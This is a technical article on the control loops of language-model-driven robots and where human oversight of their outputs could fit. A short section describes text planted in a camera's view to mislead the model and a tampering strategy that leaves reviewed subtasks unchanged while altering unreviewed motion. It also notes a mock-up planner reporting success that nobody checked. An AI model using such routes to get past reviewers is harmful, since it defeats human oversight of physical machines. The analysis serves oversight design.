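# Control rates in language-model-driven robots and where human review could fit

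## The three control loops and four ways to review them

A language-model-driven robot takes an instruction in ordinary words, such as "put the bowl in the dishwasher", and computes its own movements from camera images and joint sensors. Several programs divide this work and run at very different speeds. The slowest produces the next step of the task every few seconds or faster, while the fastest sends commands to the motors about a thousand times a second. In human review, a person inspects some of these outputs and can approve, correct or stop them. What a person can usefully inspect depends heavily on which program produced the output.

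### Loops, rates and delays

Each of these programs is a closed control loop, like a thermostat. It takes a measurement, computes an output, and measures again to see the output's effect. Feedback matters most when something unexpected happens. In its announcement *Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid robot maker Figure says that most humanoids replay motions that engineers planned offline, with little feedback, and that their behaviour breaks down if an object shifts.

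The control rate is the number of outputs a loop issues per second, in hertz (Hz). Its inverse is the period, so a loop at 200 Hz issues one output every 5 milliseconds. Latency is the delay between an observation and the output computed from it, and it can differ from the period.

In the simplest design, each pass through the model yields one output, so latency sets the control rate. *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists a latency of 166 milliseconds for OpenVLA, an open robot model, and a rate of 6 Hz, which is what one output per pass would give. For π0, another model, it lists 73 milliseconds and up to 50 Hz. At that latency, one output per pass would give at most about 14 Hz. π0 can reach 50 Hz because each pass yields an action chunk, a short sequence of future motion targets.

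A robot can receive commands at a high rate even when they are based on old information. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports an end-to-end latency of about 250 milliseconds and an effective control rate of 50 Hz for Google's Gemini Robotics. That robot receives a new target every 20 milliseconds, but even the newest target is based on an image about a quarter of a second old. Published rates can also overstate the actual rate. *MomentMem* (2026) reports a control rate of 15 Hz, but its model runs on a remote server and the figure excludes the time spent waiting for the model's answers. The actual rate is lower, by an amount that depends on the network.

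### Why one large model does not run every loop

Large models are slow. RT-2, the first model to turn images and words directly into robot actions, had 55 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and ran at 1 to 3 Hz, according to Kadam and Parsa's table. Even at 3 Hz, its outputs are a third of a second apart, and a bowl that slips from a gripper falls about half a metre in that time. Contact and balance change within milliseconds, and a walking robot has to respond to those changes to stay upright.

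Small models are fast, but they lack the broad knowledge that lets a large model recognise an unfamiliar object or interpret a loosely worded request. *Helix*, Figure's announcement of its earlier model for a humanoid's upper body, gives this trade-off as the reason for splitting the work between two networks. A 7-billion-parameter network interprets the scene and the instruction at 7 to 9 Hz, and an 80-million-parameter network moves the body at 200 Hz. They run asynchronously, so the fast network uses the slow one's latest result without waiting for the next.

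Running the large model more often would also gain little. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Leap-VLA* that the meaning of a scene (which objects are present, roughly where they are, what the task requires) changes about once a second, whereas reactive control needs 20 to 50 outputs a second. A large model that ran at every control step would spend most of its computation on images whose meaning had not changed since the previous one.

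In *NebulaVLA*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of running the two halves of their model at different rates on a real two-armed robot. Average latency fell from 115 to 42 milliseconds, and success at picking and placing objects rose from 87% to 92%.

The drawback is that the fast loop works from an outdated reading of the scene. Yang and colleagues tested this on simulated tabletop tasks. A policy succeeded 97.5% of the time when the slow model refreshed its reading at the same rate as in training. A policy trained in lockstep with the slow model, but run with a refresh only every two seconds, succeeded 61.4% of the time. Training on deliberately outdated readings raised success to 95.5%. The exact figures are specific to that simulator, but the problem arises in any robot whose loops run at different speeds.

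This layering predates language models. Traditional humanoids, as Figure describes them, had separate controllers for walking and for handling objects, and a hand-written program switched between them: walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp, walk again. When researchers first added language models to robots, they put them on top of this kind of control system. In *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics*, Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues (2025) describe early systems in which the language model typically chose from a fixed set of movements. They reserve the name vision-language-action model (VLA) for systems that take images and instructions and generate the control commands directly. Newer robots still divide control into layers by speed, but they use trained networks in more of those layers.

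### One instruction on its way down

Suppose someone tells a humanoid to put the bowl in the dishwasher. The planner, a language or vision-language model, breaks the instruction into steps, called subtasks, and tracks progress. The first subtask might be "walk to the dishwasher and open it", followed by "pick up the bowl". Each usually lasts several seconds. Some planners pass the subtask down as text, others as a list of numbers that doesn't translate directly into words. The planner can also call the lower layers as software tools. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that can call action models or navigation programs that developers attach to it.

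The action policy is the VLA. It uses the current subtask, the camera images and the state of the robot's body to compute motion targets, such as where the wrist should be a moment from now or how far the fingers should close. A reach for the bowl consists of a few hundred consecutive targets, and no single one means much to a human reader.

The lowest loop, the joint controller, compares each target with readings from the joint sensors and drives the motors to reduce the difference. It also compensates for whatever the policy left out, such as the weight of the bowl. In *HEX* (2026), the humanoid's low-level controller runs at a higher rate than the policy and uses feedback from the body to keep the robot upright. These corrections can make the actual motion differ from the targets, a discrepancy that *HWAM* (2026) attributes to the layered design.

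If the bowl is wet, all three loops may have to respond. The joint controller absorbs the jolt as the weight shifts. A few images later, the policy tightens the fingers. If the bowl still ends up on the floor, the planner has to issue a different subtask.

### Published rates

Developers report these rates unevenly. Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose robot models, gives no fixed rate for the planner in its recent system, *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). The subtask changes when the robot should move on to something else, and either a learned planner or a human supervisor can supply the new one. Two research systems for tasks that require memory, one in *MemER* (Sridhar, Pan and colleagues, 2025) and one in the benchmark *RoboMemArena* (2026), run planners at close to one output a second. *WB-WAM* (2026) covers a Unitree G1 humanoid with an additional loop between policy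 and motors. In the table, a dash marks a layer without a figure.

| System | Planner | Action policy | Layers below the policy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 7–9 Hz | 200 Hz | – | Figure |
| Helix 02 | not disclosed | 200 Hz | 1,000 Hz | Figure |
| π0.7 | when the subtask changes | 50 Hz; 20 Hz on UR5e arms | simple feedback controller, no rate given | Ai and colleagues |
| GR00T N1 (NVIDIA) | 10 Hz | 120 Hz | – | Kadam and Parsa |
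| Gemini Robotics (2025) | – | 50 Hz, latency about 250 ms | – | Kadam and Parsa |
| NebulaVLA | 10 Hz | 20 Hz | – | Zhao and colleagues |
| MemER | about 1 Hz | about 2 new chunks a second | – | Sridhar and colleagues |
| RoboMemArena's system | 1.06 Hz | 3.4 new chunks a second | – | *RoboMemArena* |
| WB-WAM on Unitree G1 | – | 20 Hz | tracking at 50 Hz, motor commands at 500 Hz | *WB-WAM* |
| OpenVLA | no separate planner | 6 Hz | – | Yu and colleagues |

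The stack is often summarised as a planner at one hertz, a policy at tens of hertz and motor control at a kilohertz, which is a serviceable rule of thumb, but the table contains an exception to each figure. The planners of Helix, GR00T N1 and NebulaVLA run at around 10 Hz, and π0.7's planner responds to events instead of running at a fixed rate. Helix's policy runs well above tens of hertz, and the Unitree G1 receives motor commands at 500 Hz. The ratio of policy rate to planner rate also varies, and is two in NebulaVLA and more than twenty in Helix.

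The policy column also mixes two quantities. The figures for MemER and RoboMemArena count new chunks, each of which holds many motion targets, so MemER's figure of 2 does not mean its robot moves a hundred times more coarsely than Helix. Kadam and Parsa warn against ranking models by such numbers at all, because developers measure speed in different ways and on different hardware.

A planner runs more often than its plan changes. MemER's planner produces a subtask about once a second, but it can produce the same one, such as "look in left bin", several times in a row. A reviewer would have something new to judge only when the subtask changes.

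Outsiders cannot work out how many outputs a reviewer would face in some prominent systems, because the developers have not published the necessary rates. Google DeepMind (2026) described Gemini Robotics 2 as carrying out task sequences of several minutes with hundreds of decisions, but Google has not published the control rates behind them or the rate at which Gemini Robotics ER 2 produces plans. In its announcement of Helix 02, Figure calls the planning layer slow but does not give its rate.

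### Four minutes in a kitchen

In Figure's main demonstration of Helix 02, the robot takes four minutes to unload a dishwasher, put the dishes away, reload the machine and start it. Figure counts 61 actions, or one about every four seconds. Over the same four minutes, a policy running at 200 Hz issues 48,000 outputs, and a joint controller running at 1,000 Hz issues 240,000 motor commands. Each action therefore involves, on average, almost 800 policy outputs and 4,000 motor commands.

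These totals assume that both loops held their stated rates throughout, and the 61 is Figure's count of visible actions, not a log of the planner's outputs. Even so, the orders of magnitude are hard to dispute. Someone who spent one second reviewing each policy output from the four minutes would need more than 13 hours, and doing the same for the motor commands would take nearly three days without a break. Each policy output also covers every joint in the body, including the individual fingers.

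### Four ways to review

A person can stand in four different relations to this stream of outputs.

In gate review, the robot waits for approval before it executes an output. If the planner outputs "place the bowl in the lower rack", the arm stays still until someone approves. This is the only one of the four ways in which a person judges each output before it takes effect. Spending five seconds on each of the 61 approvals would add about five minutes to the four-minute run. Gate review also requires a robot that can wait, and a humanoid on two legs cannot delay its balance corrections while somebody reads them.

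In watch-and-stop review, the robot acts without pausing while a reviewer watches and can halt it. This works only if the reviewer notices a problem and reacts in time to prevent damage, which is plausible when the robot is carrying a bowl to the wrong cupboard but much less so when it is about to crush the bowl.

With advance limits, people set bounds on speed, force, space or permitted actions beforehand, and software or hardware enforces them, if necessary a thousand times a second, so no reviewer has to keep up. But the people who set the bounds have to anticipate what could go wrong, and a limit on force does not stop a robot from gently putting the wrong object in the dishwasher.

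After-the-fact review means inspecting logs or video once the motion is over. The reviewer can take as long as needed, slow the recording down, and examine any layer that the robot logged. Any damage, such as a broken bowl, has already happened, so the review can only help the next run.

Any of these can operate at different granularities, meaning the size of the unit under review: one motor command, one action chunk, one subtask or one whole task. Gate review of the kitchen run would require one approval if the unit is the whole task, 61 if it is one of Figure's actions and 240,000 if it is a motor command. A larger unit gives the reviewer more time but leaves more of the motion unexamined. The term "human oversight" of a robot is therefore vague unless both the way of reviewing and the unit are specified.

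The reviewer can also be a program. Yang and colleagues found that their policy kept handling the objects in front of it even when the instruction did not fit the scene. They trained a check on the slow model that freezes the robot in such cases, which amounts to gate review by a machine.

### When someone interferes

This matters for ordinary mistakes, and more when an attacker may have influenced the robot. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* that an attacker can manipulate information the model relies on, for instance by placing text where the robot's camera will read it, without breaking into a motor controller. A trick that makes a chatbot write something harmful can make a robot pick up the wrong object or freeze in place.

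Timing makes defense harder here. Liu and colleagues note that a small error at one step alters the next observation and can grow over a long task, that a collision or a dropped object may be irreversible, and that any check during operation has to fit a strict latency budget. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), another survey, lists the same difficulties.

Unlike an accidental fault, a deliberate one can also be designed to avoid the reviewer. If an attacker can find out that a person approves every subtask and that nobody examines the motion targets, the obvious course is to leave the subtasks unchanged and tamper with the motion.

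## The planner: what it sends down and whether a person can read it

A person can approve every subtask only if the planner expresses subtasks in a form people can read. Many planners write short sentences. Others issue function calls or pictures of the intended result, and some pass the action policy only a list of numbers. A reviewer's options at this layer depend on which form the developers chose and when the planner issues each subtask.

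### The planner's cycle

*Hi Robot* (2025) describes a system that adds a planner to the π0 action policy. The planner takes the current camera images and the user's request, which can be as loose as "can you get me something sweet?", and writes a short command such as "pick up KitKat". The policy receives this command instead of the request, along with the images and the positions of the joints and gripper. If a user mentions a pickle allergy, the policy never receives that information, so the planner has to leave pickles out of its commands. In π0.7, by contrast, Ai and colleagues give the policy both the overall task and the current subtask.

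Hi Robot's planner runs once a second, or immediately if the user speaks or types. A planner could instead wait until software detects that the command is complete, but the simple timer worked well. The planner in *VP-VLA* (2026) runs in response to events rather than on a timer.

Gemini Robotics ER 2, Google's planner, needs a prompt for every cycle because video frames alone do not trigger reasoning, according to Google's developer guide, *Robotics with streaming*. The guide suggests a "heartbeat" in which the developer's program sends the latest frame once a second, with a text prompting the model to acknowledge that the current step is going well, issue the next step, or report that the robot has reached the goal. The heartbeat can continue while the robot moves, so the planner can check whether a grasp is holding. But the guide gives a limit of one frame a second, so a hand that crosses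 the gripper's path between two frames never appears in the planner's input.

According to Figure, the planner and policy in Helix communicate through one vector in shared memory. The planner keeps overwriting the vector, and the policy reads the current value each time it computes a target, without waiting for the planner. π0.7 works in much the same way, with subtasks from a separate thread.

This keeps the motion smooth, but the robot also continues when the planner sends nothing new. If a reviewer holds back the next subtask, the policy goes on executing the previous one, so a developer who wants gate review has to specify what the robot does while it waits.

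### Subtasks as text

A planner's output is easiest to review when it is a sentence. π0.7 accepts subtasks such as "open the fridge door" from a person as well as from its planner, so Ai and colleagues could coach the robot through kitchen tasks for which they had collected no robot data. To get a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person gave one instruction at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato". The team then trained a planner on the coaching instructions, and the robot did about as well with that planner as with the live coach. Someone who rejects one of the planner's subtasks can type a better one, and the policy will handle it the same way.

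In Hi Robot, the user's remarks go to the planner, not to the policy. If the user says "that's not trash", the planner has to turn the remark into a command to put the bowl back, and it can fail to pass the correction on. The planner can also include a spoken reply in its output. Software plays the reply to the user and removes it before the command reaches the policy, so a person who hears a reassuring answer still has to read the command to know what the policy received.

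Two experiments suggest that the planner's commands are worth getting right. When an expert typed commands in place of Hi Robot's planner, the policy executed them almost flawlessly, which suggests that poor commands were the main cause of failure in that system. In *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), a person could interrupt a robot arm and issue new commands, at least two seconds apart, and the arm completed nearly all its tasks. In both experiments the person composed the commands, a bigger role than approving or rejecting a planner's, so the results are best read as an upper limit on what a reviewer could achieve.

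Some bad commands are obvious from the text. When the Hi Robot team used GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, as the planner, it issued commands such as "pick up bermuda triangle". Other bad commands look sensible to anyone who can't see the scene. GPT-4o sometimes labelled every object "plate" or "spoon", or issued a command to pick up something new while the gripper was still full. The human evaluator who scored these planners therefore compared each command with the current scene as well as the user's request. Systems without a planner produced no commands to score, so the evaluator had to guess the intention from the robot's behaviour.

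Text can also contain references that a reader cannot understand without an image. Chen and colleagues trained action policies to follow commands at several levels of detail, from "put the carrot in the pot" through "move left" to "grasp the object at [x, y]", where [x, y] is a pixel position in the camera image. When the person giving commands could use only one style, commands about motion worked best overall, and pixel positions worked best with unfamiliar objects that the policy could not identify by name. Ordinary task and subtask wording did not come first in any category. Developers therefore have a reason to favour commands that a reviewer cannot judge from the words alone.

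Drawing the point on the camera image would solve much of this and should take little work. Chen and colleagues' interface already does the reverse, filling in the numbers when the operator clicks on the image. The planner in *VP-VLA* itself outputs an image marked to show the policy where to act.

Some planners also write out reasons. Chen and colleagues trained one to explain each command before issuing it. Google's Gemini model had written the training explanations after the fact, from the first image of each subtask. An explanation from a planner trained this way can help a reviewer notice that the planner has misread the scene, but it is weak evidence of what produced the command.

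π0.7's prompt contains the subtask and other settings that shape the motion, for example "Speed: 8000. Quality: 5. Mistake: false." The speed setting is a length for the whole task in time steps, so 8000 means 160 seconds at 50 Hz. Ai and colleagues set this target to be faster than about 85% of the recorded examples. A reviewer who sees only the subtask, such as "pick up the peeler", will not know the target speed.

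### Tool calls

Gemini Robotics ER 2 outputs only text and moves a robot by calling functions that a developer has declared, such as a navigation program or an action policy. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), ER 2 observes the room, works out the steps, coordinates with the action policy to carry them out, and tracks progress until the task is done.

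How readable a call is depends on its arguments. A call to a navigation function with the argument "kitchen" is as plain as a sentence. In a harder example from Google's *Task orchestration*, the model moves a blue block into an orange bowl with nine calls to a simulated arm. It is easy to follow the gripper as it opens, descends, closes, rises, travels, descends and opens again. But the positions are pairs of numbers, such as (160, 440) and (−250, 60), measured from an origin in the image, so a reader can't tell from the text whether the block is at (160, 440).

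In this example, the model's closing statement that it has completed the task is little evidence that it did. The model receives one photograph at the start, and the sample code returns "success" after every call regardless of what happened. The example is a mock-up, and a real robot could return real results, but a reviewer should find out where the results come from before relying on the planner's report.

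Tool calls also suit gate review because the set of functions is finite. When Boston Dynamics connected Gemini Robotics to its four-legged robot Spot, its engineers limited the model to navigating, capturing images, and identifying, grasping and placing objects, according to the company's *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*. A reviewer of that robot knows every kind of request that can arrive, and the list limits in advance what the model can request.

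Each call also passes through the developer's program, which executes it and returns the result. That program could hold a call until a person approves it, with no change to the model. Google requires developers to mark physical actions as "blocking", so that the model waits for the robot to finish before it chooses the next step. A pause for approval would then affect the model in the same way as a slow movement.

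A reviewer would have more time if the next step were visible early. Google says in its launch announcement that ER 2 can work out the next step while the robot is still acting. If a developer displayed that step, someone could approve it before the robot needed it. With blocking calls, however, the request arrives only after the robot has finished acting. Human approval also does not make the model suitable for dangerous work. In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical applications.

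### Pictures of the intended result

The sentence "open the fridge door" doesn't specify where the gripper should grip the handle. π0.7 can supply that detail with subgoal images, which a separate image-generating model produces from the current camera views and the subtask. These images show how the scene should look a few seconds later from the front and wrist cameras. The system produces new ones when the subtask changes, or after four seconds if it has not.

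A reviewer could use such a picture to check details that the text leaves open, such as whether the gripper is heading for the right handle. The policy also uses the pictures. Ai and colleagues trained it to move food from the fridge to the microwave, and when they asked it to do the reverse, the subgoal images were critical to success.

A subgoal image shows where a motion should end but not the path the arm will take. An image of a knife lying in a drawer looks the same whether the arm lowered the knife carefully or swept it past someone's face. The policy also isn't forced to follow the image, and it can run without one. Ai and colleagues included subgoal images in only a quarter of the training examples.

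A person would also find it hard to keep up. One set of images takes 1.25 seconds to produce on four high-end NVIDIA processors, and the robot keeps moving in the meantime, so a new subtask can take effect before its images exist. The images refresh every four seconds even if the subtask never changes, so a four-minute task produces about sixty sets of up to three images each.

### Latent vectors

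Helix's planner compresses the camera image, the robot's state and the instruction into a single latent vector, so a reviewer has no sentence, call or picture to inspect at this point in the stack. Figure trained the planner and the policy together to produce motion that matched recorded demonstrations, and nothing in that training favoured a vector that a person could interpret.

The planner in Figure's Helix 02 passes the policy only a sequence of such vectors, which a person cannot read. Figure illustrates what the planner can specify with sentences such as "Carry the bowls to the counter", but the policy does not receive those sentences. A reviewer can read the original instruction and watch the resulting motion.

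Some developers give their vectors a more definite meaning. In *DIAL* (2026), the planner's vector predicts a future subgoal and is trained to match the visual features of the real subgoal. It therefore represents a scene, much as π0.7's subgoal images do, but a person can't view it as a picture. A developer could find the closest match among recorded images and show that to a reviewer, though the match might differ from the prediction in the detail the planner got wrong.

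*Fast-ThinkAct* (2026) calls its latent plans "verbalizable", meaning that they can be put into words. This would help a reviewer, but the robot's action model takes its input from intermediate results stored inside the planner's network, not from the words. A reviewer who approves the wording has to trust that it is an accurate translation of the plan.

### Why subtask boundaries suit a gate

When the planner's output is readable, the natural time to ask for approval is between subtasks. Subtasks are discrete and usually seconds apart, and the robot can often pause between them. π0.7 followed sequences of three to six instructions in tests in unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms. An arm that has closed a microwave can stay where it is before opening the fridge, and pausing only delays the task. Approving the words does not ensure that the motion will match them.

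However, the boundary between subtasks is a machine's estimate. In Google's tests, ER 2 sorted video frames into five levels of task progress with 57.4% accuracy. It did better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. If the planner ends a subtask too early, the request for approval arrives before the robot has finished it. Helix's policy outputs its own estimate of the percentage completed, which Figure uses to chain behaviours together. A person can read that number, unlike the latent vector, but it only indicates when one behaviour ends, not what comes next.

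### Long motions and sudden revisions

Some subtasks are so large that a single approval is not much of a check. π0.7 can carry out "take out the trash" from that instruction alone. Ai and colleagues' scoring sheet for the task includes opening the cabinet under the sink, moving the bin out, removing the full bag, fitting a new one and putting the bin back. A reviewer who approves the instruction approves all of these steps at once. "Peel the cucumber" is a shorter task, but it involves many strokes with a blade and no boundary between them.

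In other cases the plan has boundaries between steps, but the motion runs through them. In Figure's kitchen demonstration, Helix 02 walks while holding dishes and closes a drawer with its hip when its hands are full. Older humanoids stopped between walking and reaching, which slowed them down, but each stop would have been a convenient moment to wait for a person.

The planner can also change course halfway through a motion. Hi Robot's planner runs every second, while the skills in its training data generally last one to three seconds, so many planning cycles fall in the middle of a skill. Most of these should repeat the current command. If a gate holds a different command for human approval, the robot must either keep executing the command that the planner has already replaced or freeze, possibly with a full glass in the air. The new command may also be urgent. By the time a person has approved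 "stop pouring", the cup may have overflowed. A sensible gate would let stop commands through immediately and hold only those that start something new.

### Toasting a bagel

One of π0.7's test tasks was to toast half a bagel in a toaster oven and serve it on a plate from an overhead cabinet. The table shows how a planner might issue the task, step by step. The steps follow Ai and colleagues' scoring sheet, except that loading the bagel is split into two steps. The planner's outputs are invented to show the different forms they can take.

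| Planner output | What a reviewer needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "open the toaster oven" | Text alone | A sensible first step with a named appliance |
| "pick up the object at [412, 310]" | Camera image | The point could lie on the bagel or on the knife beside it |
| Predicted image of the bagel on the rack | The image itself | It shows whether the bagel is to lie flat and clear of the door |
| "close the toaster oven" | Text alone | Correct if the bagel went in |
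| "turn the knob" | Motion | The toasting time depends on how far the knob turns |
| "take a plate from the overhead cabinet" | Text alone | The choice of object and place is clear |
| "take out the toast" | Motion | The grip has to hold hot bread without crushing it |
| "put the toast on the plate" | Text alone | The object and destination are clear |

A reviewer can approve four of the eight outputs from text, but only as decisions about what to do next. "Take a plate from the overhead cabinet" is the right decision even if the gripper then pulls the whole stack down. The approvals also depend on one another. "Close the toaster oven" is correct only if the bagel is inside, so a reviewer without a camera view has to trust that the previous step worked.

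Better wording could make some rows easier to judge. "Turn the knob to four minutes" would let a reviewer reject a bad toasting time in advance, although the reviewer would have to watch the motion to see where the knob stopped. No wording would let the reviewer tell in advance whether the gripper will crush the toast.

If the planner sent latent vectors, as Helix 02's does, all eight rows would require motion, because the reviewer could read only the original request to toast a bagel and would then have to watch the robot.

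## The action policy: short stretches of motion computed in advance

The subtask "take out the toast" doesn't specify how fast the gripper approaches the rack, or where and how far the fingers close. The action policy fills in these details one action chunk at a time, and it computes each chunk before the robot carries it out. In principle, a person could therefore inspect a chunk in advance, but the robot needs it almost immediately and its contents are hard to read.

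### From camera image to motion

In π0.7, a cycle begins with an observation, which consists of the current images from up to four cameras, a few older images, and the robot's joint positions. The policy combines this with the current subtask and computes a chunk of 50 motion targets. It starts from 50 random targets and adjusts them all together, in five rounds, until they form a coherent movement. In the experiments of Ai and colleagues, the robot then executes 15 or 25 of these targets and discards the rest when it switches to a chunk based on a newer observation.

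The policy therefore runs at two rates. On most of π0.7's robots, it delivers a target every 20 milliseconds (50 Hz), so a chunk of 50 targets covers one second of motion. The replanning interval is 15 or 25 targets, which last 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, so the network computes only two or three chunks a second. The UR5e arms run at 20 Hz, so the same 50-target chunk lasts 2.5 seconds and the replanning interval is 0.75 or 1.25 seconds.

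All the targets in a chunk are computed from the same observation. If the computation takes a tenth of a second and the robot then executes 25 targets over half a second, the image it is acting on is between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds old. A hand moving at one metre a second can travel more than half a metre in 0.6 seconds.

### Keeping the motion continuous

The simplest way to run such a policy is synchronously. The robot executes its 25 targets, then stops and waits for the next chunk, which causes visible pauses. In asynchronous execution, the network computes the next chunk while the robot is still moving, which removes the pauses but can cause a jolt when the robot switches chunks. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) gives the example of an arm whose old chunk takes it over an obstacle and whose new chunk takes it underneath. Either path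 would work, but switching halfway makes the arm lurch, and averaging the two paths could send it straight into the obstacle.

Real-time chunking makes each new chunk continue smoothly from the old one. If computing a new chunk takes as long as executing five targets, the robot will execute five more targets from the old chunk in the meantime. Real-time chunking copies those five to the start of the new chunk, keeps them fixed, and computes the rest to follow from them, much as photo software fills in a missing part of a picture. The old chunk's later targets also influence the new ones, but less the further ahead they lie. The policy can still respond to the new image, but it changes course gradually.

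The three researchers tested real-time chunking on two-armed robots with six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, and added delays of 100 and 200 milliseconds. Real-time chunking worked as fast with the delays as without them, while synchronous execution slowed in proportion to the delay. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms oscillate violently enough at either delay to trigger the robot's protective stop.

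π0.7 uses a later version, which Black, Ren and colleagues (2025) describe in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*. During training, the network receives the correct first few targets of a recorded motion and learns to produce the remainder. It needs no extra computation when the robot runs. On π0.6, the predecessor of π0.7, the delay between observation and new chunk averaged 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original method. The number of targets supplied in training varies because real delays vary. For π0.7 it ranges from 0 to 12, which prepares the policy for delays of up to 240 milliseconds at 50 Hz.

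*Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) explains that the frozen targets are based on an older observation than the rest of the chunk. This matters for safety because, if the new image shows a hand in the way, the policy can change only the targets after the frozen ones.

### How long a reviewer would have

If a developer applies gate review to single chunks and the robot must keep moving, the review adds to the delay, and two limits apply to the total delay.

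One limit on review time is that π0.7 was trained with delays of up to 240 milliseconds. If its computation takes 108 milliseconds, as on π0.6, that leaves 132 milliseconds, about as long as a blink, for displaying the chunk, understanding it and sending back the reviewer's answer. π0.7 also processes older images and sometimes subgoal images, so its computation may take longer and leave less time for review.

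A developer could train the policy for longer delays, but with a long enough delay the robot would run out of targets. Suppose a chunk has H targets, the robot executes s targets between the start of one computation and the start of the next, and the total delay lasts d targets. When a new computation begins, the current chunk has H − s targets left, which must last until the new chunk takes over, so d can be at most H − s. The next computation also has to wait for the reviewer's decision, because the new chunk must continue from whatever the robot will execute, so d can be at most s as well. Both conditions hold only if d is no more than half of H. For a chunk of 50 targets, that is 25 targets, or half a second at 50 Hz.

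The table applies both limits to π0.7's two control rates, again with 108 milliseconds for the computation. The last column gives the age of the observation when the robot switches to the next chunk, if it executes 25 targets from each chunk.

| Robot and limit | Longest total delay | Left for the reviewer | Oldest observation in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz, delay covered by training | 0.24 s | 0.13 s | 0.74 s |
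| 50 Hz, until targets run out | 0.50 s | 0.39 s | 1.0 s |
| 20 Hz, delay covered by training | 0.60 s | 0.49 s | 1.85 s |
| 20 Hz, until targets run out | 1.25 s | 1.14 s | 2.5 s |

The slower arms look more promising, but their reviewer would be approving motion based on a scene up to two and a half seconds old. The reviewer would also have to make 480 decisions in a four-minute task with 25 targets per chunk at 50 Hz, or 800 with 15 targets per chunk. The robot doesn't execute every target in the chunk under review. It has already passed the first few by the time the chunk is ready, and it will discard the last ones, so a reviewer who rejects a chunk because of its final movement may be rejecting a movement the robot would never have made.

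The robot could instead stop after every chunk and wait for approval. At one second each, those 480 approvals would add eight minutes to the four-minute task. The stops also affect the quality of the motion. Black, Galliker and Levine found that real-time chunking finished tasks sooner than synchronous execution even after they subtracted the pauses, which suggests that the robot made fewer mistakes when it kept moving.

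Stopping is worse if something else in the scene keeps moving. In *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick a red cube from a conveyor belt. When the arm executed ten targets at a time and waited for the next chunk, it succeeded in 20% of trials. Asynchronous methods with the same number of targets succeeded in 60% to 75%. Each setting had only about 20 trials, but the gap is large. The arm was waiting a fraction of a second for a computer. If it waited one second for a person, the cube would move five centimetres on the faster belt.

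### Longer stretches without a new image

Longer chunks would give a reviewer more time, but the robot would also act for longer without new information. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in simulation. Their benchmark keeps a robot's tasks the same but changes its hardware or settings, including the control rate. They took models trained at 20 Hz and ran them at other rates, with the same total time for the task. At 5 Hz, the average success rate of eight models fell from 93% to 15%.

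OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA, executes eight targets per chunk, which takes 0.4 seconds at 20 Hz but 1.6 seconds at 5 Hz. At 5 Hz, its success rate fell to about a tenth of its normal level. The slower control rate gave the model fewer steps to finish the task and also lengthened the gaps between observations, so Cui and colleagues corrected one at a time. When the model had four times as long to finish, its success rate recovered to 21% of normal. When it instead received a new observation every 0.4 seconds, as in training, its success rate recovered to 80% of normal. They estimate that acting without new observations accounted for about 78% of the loss and the time limit for about 12%.

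The loss came largely from the arm's own errors, not from changes in the scene, because the objects in these simulations don't move unless the robot touches them. At 5 Hz the arm has more time to follow each command and moves much further than intended. In one replayed chunk, it travelled 17 centimetres instead of 5. A new image would show the overshoot, but a model in the middle of a chunk issues the next command without using one.

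The effect varies by model. π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, requests a new chunk every five targets, and at 5 Hz the time limit accounted for about 61% of its loss. At 100 Hz it scored 0.929, but the score fell to 0.490 when Cui and colleagues forced it to execute its full chunks of ten. A full chunk lasts only a tenth of a second at 100 Hz, less than the quarter of a second π0.5 normally goes without a new image at 20 Hz, so the time between images is not the only factor. The model's commands had different effects than in training, and each additional command before the next image could add to the error.

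These experiments changed both the control rate and the length of the gaps, so we can't use them to predict exactly how much a longer chunk would hurt performance on a correctly configured robot. Li and colleagues tested the effect of chunk length more directly by training versions of π0.5 with chunks of different lengths. In two simulated benchmarks with moving objects, chunks of about one second worked best. With longer chunks, the robot kept following a plan for an object that had since moved.

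Very short stretches also cause problems. In *DAM-VLA* (Vanjani, Li and colleagues, 2026), a robot with a 200 Hz controller pressed a soap dispenser and wiped a whiteboard. It succeeded every time when it replanned about 8 or about 17 times a second, but at 17 its motion was less smooth and the tasks took longer. Beyond 17, success declined because the model could not process images fast enough. Li and colleagues found another problem in one of their policies, which barely moved the robot during the first few targets of each chunk. If it replanned too soon, the camera images had barely changed, so it computed the same slow start again and the robot stayed nearly still. That policy did best with 15 targets per chunk, while a less extensively trained version did best with 5.

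The best replanning interval therefore varies between policies, and developers are working on ways to choose it automatically. *Policy-Aligned Predictive Verification for Adaptive VLA Action-Chunk Execution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier that estimates how much of a chunk is worth executing, though it works on the policy's internal representations, which a person couldn't read. In the robots here, the intervals that work well range from about an eighth of a second to a little over one second, so there is little room to lengthen chunks to give a reviewer time.

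### What a person could see in a chunk

Even with enough time, a reviewer would need something they could understand, and the chunk is a table of numbers. In *GeoPredict* (2025), which builds on π0, a chunk for a single arm has 350 numbers, arranged in 50 rows of seven: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation, and one for how far the gripper is open. Software can easily check them for excessive speed, but a person can't tell from them whether the hand is moving towards the toast or the heating element, because the numbers don't describe the objects.

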